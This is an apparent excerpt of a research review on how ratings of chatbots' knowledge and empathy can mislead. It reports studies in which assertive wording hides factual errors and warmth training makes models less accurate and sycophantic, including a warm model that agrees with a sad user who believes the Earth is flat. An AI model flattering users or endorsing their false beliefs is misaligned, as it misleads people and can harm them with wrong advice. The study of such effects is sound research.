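| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Would follow its advice: students told the answers | Would follow its advice: students not told | Often wrong: students told the answers | Often wrong: students not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
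| Always right | 4.1 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Right half the time | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Always wrong | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Students who didn't learn the answers noticed some difference between an assistant that was always right and one that wasn't. But they gave the same scores to an assistant that was right half the time and one that was always wrong.

On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed with the student. When students hadn't been told the answers to the earlier questions, they accepted its view 88% to 90% of the time, whatever its record. When they had been told, they accepted it 95% of the time if the assistant had always been right and 61% if it had always been wrong. A third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to learn the answers or not, and confirmed that the assistant's record affected how persuasive it was only when students learned the answers.

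Errors were unusually hard to catch under these conditions because the students got only 49% of the questions right on their own, no better than guessing, and GPT-4.5 had instructions to be persuasive. The students did better on questions they felt sure about. When the assistant disagreed with them in the first conversation, they adopted its answer 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. Knowledge ratings therefore probably track accuracy better when raters know the subject. Longer conversations alone may not improve the ratings much.

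### Confident wording

A chatbot's tone can also make it seem more accurate. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave five language models hidden instructions to write in different styles, including cautious and authoritative ones. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each text contained a factual error. The researchers also checked 300 of the texts themselves.

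| Style of the text | Texts with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two groups put the styles in opposite orders. Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. (The figures exclude texts in which the model refused the request, which happened in 24% of the cautious ones.)

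The researchers checked only about 60 texts per style, so the difference between the 12.5% and 24.6% they found could be due to chance. The evidence is much stronger that crowdworkers reported far fewer errors than the researchers did in the assertive texts. Part of this gap may come from how the study combined answers. In its first experiment, the majority of four workers decided whether a text contained an error. If the experiment on tone used the same rule, an error that only one of the four noticed didn't count.

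Other crowdworkers rated how assertive each text was, and a separate group rated its overall quality. The two ratings correlated at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the correlation doesn't show which caused which, since good answers may sound more assertive.

They also checked discriminant validity with replies that a model had written for a different request. These misplaced replies were irrelevant, but their facts were no less accurate, and workers had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. Workers still marked more factual errors in the misplaced replies, as we would expect from a halo effect.

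These models are long out of date, and we can't infer anything about current ones from their error rates. The effect of a confident presentation on readers has held up better. In *When Should I Trust This?*, most participants saw a sign that the chatbot was either confident or unsure, such as a label, a percentage or a remark that plant experts agree. Signs of high confidence raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77, about as much as being correct did, and had a similar effect on right and wrong answers. The study isn't an exact replication, because most of the signs were separate from the answers' wording and participants rated the answers' accuracy instead of looking for errors.

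### Training a model to be warmer

A developer who wants higher empathy scores can train a chatbot to sound more caring. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether such training makes a model less accurate.

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions, which told GPT-4o to use empathy, reassurance and informal language and to validate the user's feelings. The researchers then fine-tuned five language models on the rewritten replies. To confirm that the models had become warmer, they used a program that compares how likely a text is to follow "The friend said"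 and "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

Next, the original and warm models answered the same questions from four tests:

| Test | Subject | Increase in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medicine | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 points |

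The original models' error rates had ranged from 4% to 35%. The average increase was 7.4 percentage points, after controlling for differences between tests and models. (The study's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.)

The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the study's example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

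Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls to find out whether warmth was really the cause:

- On standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The training hadn't generally made the models less capable.
- The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
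- Three of the models had the same training with replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning as such doesn't explain the result.
- Simply instructing three of the models to be warm, without training them, also increased errors, but by less and not as consistently.

The cold training is the most convincing of these controls, although the two sets of replies may have differed in more than warmth. The rewriting could also have introduced mistakes. The researchers compared only 50 warm replies with the originals, and even if all 50 were accurate, up to 6% of the full set could have contained errors. The five models also date from 2024, and companies may now have training methods that keep a model both warm and accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of adding warmth makes a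 model less accurate.

Warmth may also make people more likely to accept a chatbot's errors. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. Participants could look up anything. Those with a warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often than those with a neutral one. Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots.

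### Why a knowledge rating would miss the damage

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot for empathy and its error rate rises by 7.43 percentage points, the average in Ibrahim and colleagues' study. We can estimate how much its knowledge score would fall from the screenshot experiment, in which a wrong answer received a rating 0.148 points lower than a correct one:

expected fall = 0.0743 × 0.148 ≈ 0.011 points

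An 80% chance of detecting this difference would require about 110,000 ratings per version, based on the power formula from the eight-chatbot comparison and a standard deviation of 0.92. If the error rate rose from 20% to 27.4%, checking about 510 answers from each version against a list of correct ones would be enough to detect the change.

The estimate is very rough because it combines two unrelated experiments and assumes that each rating concerns a single answer. But even if raters were ten times as sensitive to errors, a study would need about 1,100 ratings per version. So the similar knowledge scores in the 2020 study are poor evidence that its eight chatbots were about equally accurate.

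### Empathy ratings for chatbots and health professionals

Empathy has no list of correct answers, but researchers can compare a chatbot's replies with those of healthcare professionals. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 such studies from 2023 and 2024. Chatbots received significantly higher empathy ratings in all but two, both about dermatology.

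Thirteen studies had suitable data for a *meta-analysis*, which combines results from separate studies. The average effect size was 0.87 in favour of ChatGPT (confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), which means a random chatbot reply would seem more empathic than a random professional's reply about 73% of the time. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* pooled four studies of communication with AI assistance and found a similar effect of 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60).

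The results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any particular setting. For the nine studies of GPT-4, the average effect was 1.03, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.35. That interval describes the uncertainty of the average. To predict the true effect in a new study, we also have to include the variance between studies, which Howcroft and colleagues estimate at 0.19:

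range for a new study = 1.03 ± 2.36 × √(0.19 + 0.16²) ≈ −0.07 to 2.13

The 0.16 is the standard error of the average, and 2.36 is the multiplier for nine studies. The advantage in a new study could therefore be anywhere from zero to very large.

The raters were health professionals, students, other laypeople or people standing in for patients, but never the patients who had asked the questions. All of them judged written text. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures of empathy, usually a single question. The only study with a validated questionnaire found a much smaller advantage of 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23). It was also the only study about neurology, so the questionnaire may not explain the difference.

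Length probably affects empathy scores too. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full replies seemed more empathic than the professionals' replies, but its brief replies didn't differ significantly from the professionals'. A busy doctor who writes two sentences may get a low empathy score for being brief. A high empathy score also doesn't mean the medical advice was right, and Howcroft and colleagues warn that inaccurate advice could outweigh any benefit from empathy.

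### The same reply with a different label

In nearly all of these studies, raters didn't know whether a person or a chatbot had written the reply, but real patients often will. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI or both. The advice didn't depend on the label.

People rated the advice as more empathic when it was labeled as coming from a human rather than an AI (effect size 0.27, interval 0.12 to 0.42). They also rated it as more reliable (0.28, interval 0.13 to 0.43), but not easier to understand. Advice labeled as coming from both a human and an AI scored about the same as advice labeled as coming from an AI alone.

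*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* varied the actual author of each reply separately from the author named on its label, and found that empathy ratings depended partly on the words and partly on who raters thought wrote them. Chatbot replies averaged 3.25 for empathy and physicians' replies 2.60. Both kinds scored higher, by about the same amount, when raters believed a physician had written them. Chatbot replies labelled as a physician's scored highest.

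The chatbot may not keep its advantage when every label is accurate. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people felt more heard by an AI than by a human when neither was labeled, but equally heard by both when the labels were accurate. A blind comparison may therefore overstate the advantage a chatbot would have in real use.

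People's choices don't always match their ratings either. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found that people preferred to get empathy from a human. A high score for a chatbot's reply therefore doesn't show that someone would have gone to a chatbot for empathy.

### When the impression is the right thing to measure

Researchers who study users' experience can reasonably reply that they want to measure impressions. A person's own rating is more direct evidence of whether they felt understood than any outside check. Feeling heard can also be valuable in itself. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites research in which talking about one's feelings for 25 minutes had emotional benefits, whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human. Perceived knowledge matters too, since people may stop using an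 accurate chatbot if it seems ignorant.

This defence fails when someone treats the rating as evidence that the answers are correct. A patient who reads a wrong and unsafe drug dose may still feel well informed. Even as a measure of experience, a rating can go out of date when the user discovers a mistake, as the large fall in trust in the screenshot experiment showed.

Using an empathy score as the only training target is also risky. The user who feels down and thinks the Earth is flat may well feel better understood by a chatbot that agrees with him, and training on his rating would then reward the mistake. Researchers can guard against this by checking the facts in the same conversations that people rate, as the Emory readers did when they labelled factual errors.
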